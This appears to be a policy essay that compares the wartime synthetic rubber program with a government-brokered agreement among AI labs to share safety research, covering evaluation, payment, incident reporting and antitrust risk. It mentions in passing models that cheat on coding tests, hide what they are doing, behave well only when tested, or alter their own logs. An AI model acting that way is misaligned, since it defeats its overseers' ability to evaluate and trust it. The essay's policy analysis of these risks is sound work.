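Amodei would keep export controls on chips while the United States seeks an agreement with China, and he welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Controls can gain time, but they become less effective if new methods keep reducing the number of chips developers need.

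Developers who don't take part can undermine the sharing of safety research much less than they can undermine a slowdown. If three American labs learned from one another how to catch a model that hides what it is doing, their own models would be safer whatever a developer abroad did, though the danger from that developer's models would remain.

### Who in government could judge?

Rubber Reserve had one part-time technical adviser when it most needed advice, and the wartime petroleum agency borrowed its experts from the oil companies. An AI agency would face a similar choice between having too little expertise and relying on experts with conflicts of interest. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release.

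METR has much of the ability but no authority. Anthropic gave the group unusually close access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR's researchers still found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. Amodei compares evaluators like these to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors work for a regulator that can punish the bank.

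Officials who relied on one number to avoid difficult judgments could miss important progress. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A lab would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed this and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but he warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It covers only the first stage of training. In the second, which is especially important for reasoning models, developers reward a model for good answers. An official who watched only loss might have missed much of the 2024 speed-up.

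The rubber program got good advice from Conant, Compton and Baruch, outsiders with no company to defend, but their job was easier than an AI board's would be. They could count tons of rubber and put tires on a truck to see how long they lasted. A model may behave well in every test and badly afterward, so an equally able board would have weaker evidence to work with.

### What could return to private hands?

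The government sold its rubber plants for a respectable price in 1955, but it would probably not do as well with data centers. Berg and Ho write off AI chips over four years, so chips that the government bought for a national project would be worth very little after ten years. The buildings and power supply would last longer.

Companies in a pooled AI project could not take back the methods they had shared, because once engineers from two companies have worked together, each company knows what the other knew. That was also true of rubber compounding, but rubber companies came out of the war with similar products and plenty of customers. If an AI project produced one system far better than any other, the government would have to decide who got it. Giving copies to several companies would restore competition but also spread a dangerous technology. Giving the system to one company would create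 an extraordinary monopoly, and keeping it would leave that power with officials.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders of a government project to plan for the end from the beginning, mainly with other countries in mind. The leaders would need a way to use a decisive advantage without violence or taking away their rivals' sovereignty, and she admits that this may be impossible. Domestic terms, such as those for patents, also need early attention. Rubber Reserve left its postwar patent terms vague in the rush of 1942, and thirteen years later bidders for some of the plants were still unsure what they would owe.

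### An example: three labs share safety research

Suppose a government agency brokers an agreement among three American AI labs to share safety research but not their methods for making models more capable. This would avoid the worst difficulties of a merger, but the labs would still have to settle much of what the rubber companies argued about.

Pooling safety research would first require defining it. Suppose lab A finds out how to stop a model from cheating on coding tests. The model becomes both more honest and better at programming, so A can plausibly call the method a capability and keep it private. Westover and Sheffield (2026) addressed a similar problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They wanted a definition that would let a law or a voluntary commitment limit how much computing power companies use for capabilities. In doubtful cases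 they prefer to count work as capabilities, so that companies cannot evade the limit by relabeling it.

That is sensible for a limit on computing power, but in a sharing agreement the same rule would let A keep every borderline finding. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little computing power as negligible. A pool could not do this, because a two-page note might give away a valuable training method.

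The labs could reduce the trouble by sharing problems more freely than solutions. Lab A would have to report that its model cheated, how often, and how its researchers noticed. It would have to share the fix only if the others could use it without learning A's private training methods. Some cases would still be doubtful, and a neutral referee should decide them within days, because such disputes can last for years. More than twenty years after the invention, General Tire and Firestone were still in court over where compounding began.

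In an AI pool, patents would matter less than licenses to use code, test questions and confidential reports. The labs could copy the GR-S agreements, in which each company gave the others a free license and newcomers joined on the same terms. The agency should also be able to pass safety methods to developers outside the pool, since wider use would benefit more people. Amodei says that safety methods already spread when companies publish them. A pool therefore adds little where a lab is willing to publish, and would be most useful for findings that are risky to publish, such as a new way to make a model help with a cyberattack.

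**Payment.** If a project to test AI agents costs $30 million and is worth $20 million to each of three labs, no lab would pay for it alone. If they split the cost, each pays $10 million and comes out $10 million ahead. But each would do better still if the other two paid, so the agreement should fix what everyone contributes. Labs could contribute partly in computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their computing power between uses, and outside evaluators could check those figures.

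The fund should also reward useful results, which the flat rubber royalty did not. If each lab paid in $30 million a year, the agency could set aside a tenth of the total, $9 million, for teams whose methods the other labs adopted. That amount is negligible to a company worth $2 trillion, but it could matter to the researchers if it went directly to them.

A butadiene producer could ask the technical adviser for a report only if it knew the report existed. The three labs should have to report serious incidents and failed safety tests without waiting for a request. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send critical intelligence to the President and other senior officials, as a precedent for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

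The labs would also have to test their models at comparable points. In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling of effective computing power, a measure that accounts for better methods. Anthropic's policy called for them at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a sixteenfold increase, a lab following OpenAI's policy would test four times, one following Anthropic's twice, and one following Google DeepMind's once. If one lab has reported no problem, the others need to know whether it has tested for one.

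For other requests, the labs could use a technical adviser, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests the job would be hard. Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a pool, those other developers would be the readers, so the adviser might have to tell lab B to check whether its agents were altering their own logs without saying what had gone wrong at lab A. Lab B would have to trust the advice, and the adviser would need full-time staff inside all three labs.

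The labs would be wise to keep any agreement to slow down out of the contract. Felstead thinks a lab runs little antitrust risk if it reads a warning and decides for itself to pause. If the three promised to pause whenever one of them failed a test, a court could treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output, and might condemn it without considering the safety reasons. Each lab would be somewhat safer signing separately with an auditor who could order a pause. Deadlines, inspections and penalties make a joint pause more reliable, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the labs made an agreement. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have asked for comments on new guidance for cooperation between competitors, and several respondents want it to cover AI safety.

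Suppose three AI labs agree to share their safety findings, and in March one of them discovers a safety method that also halves the cost of training. In April it gives notice that it is leaving. With a six-month notice period, the lab would still have to report its safety findings until October, and all three labs would keep the licenses they already had. But the lab could put off finishing the work until November. Rubber companies hid their private research in much the same way after 1946, and it is hard to see how any contract could prevent this.

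The agreement could at least penalize leaving and make it public. B would stop receiving the other labs' warnings, and its evaluators could announce whether it had withheld anything important. METR already has a right of this kind at Anthropic. It can disclose that the company has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. But publicity carries a risk, because if A and C learned that B had left with a secret, they might guess that it had made a breakthrough and speed up their own work.
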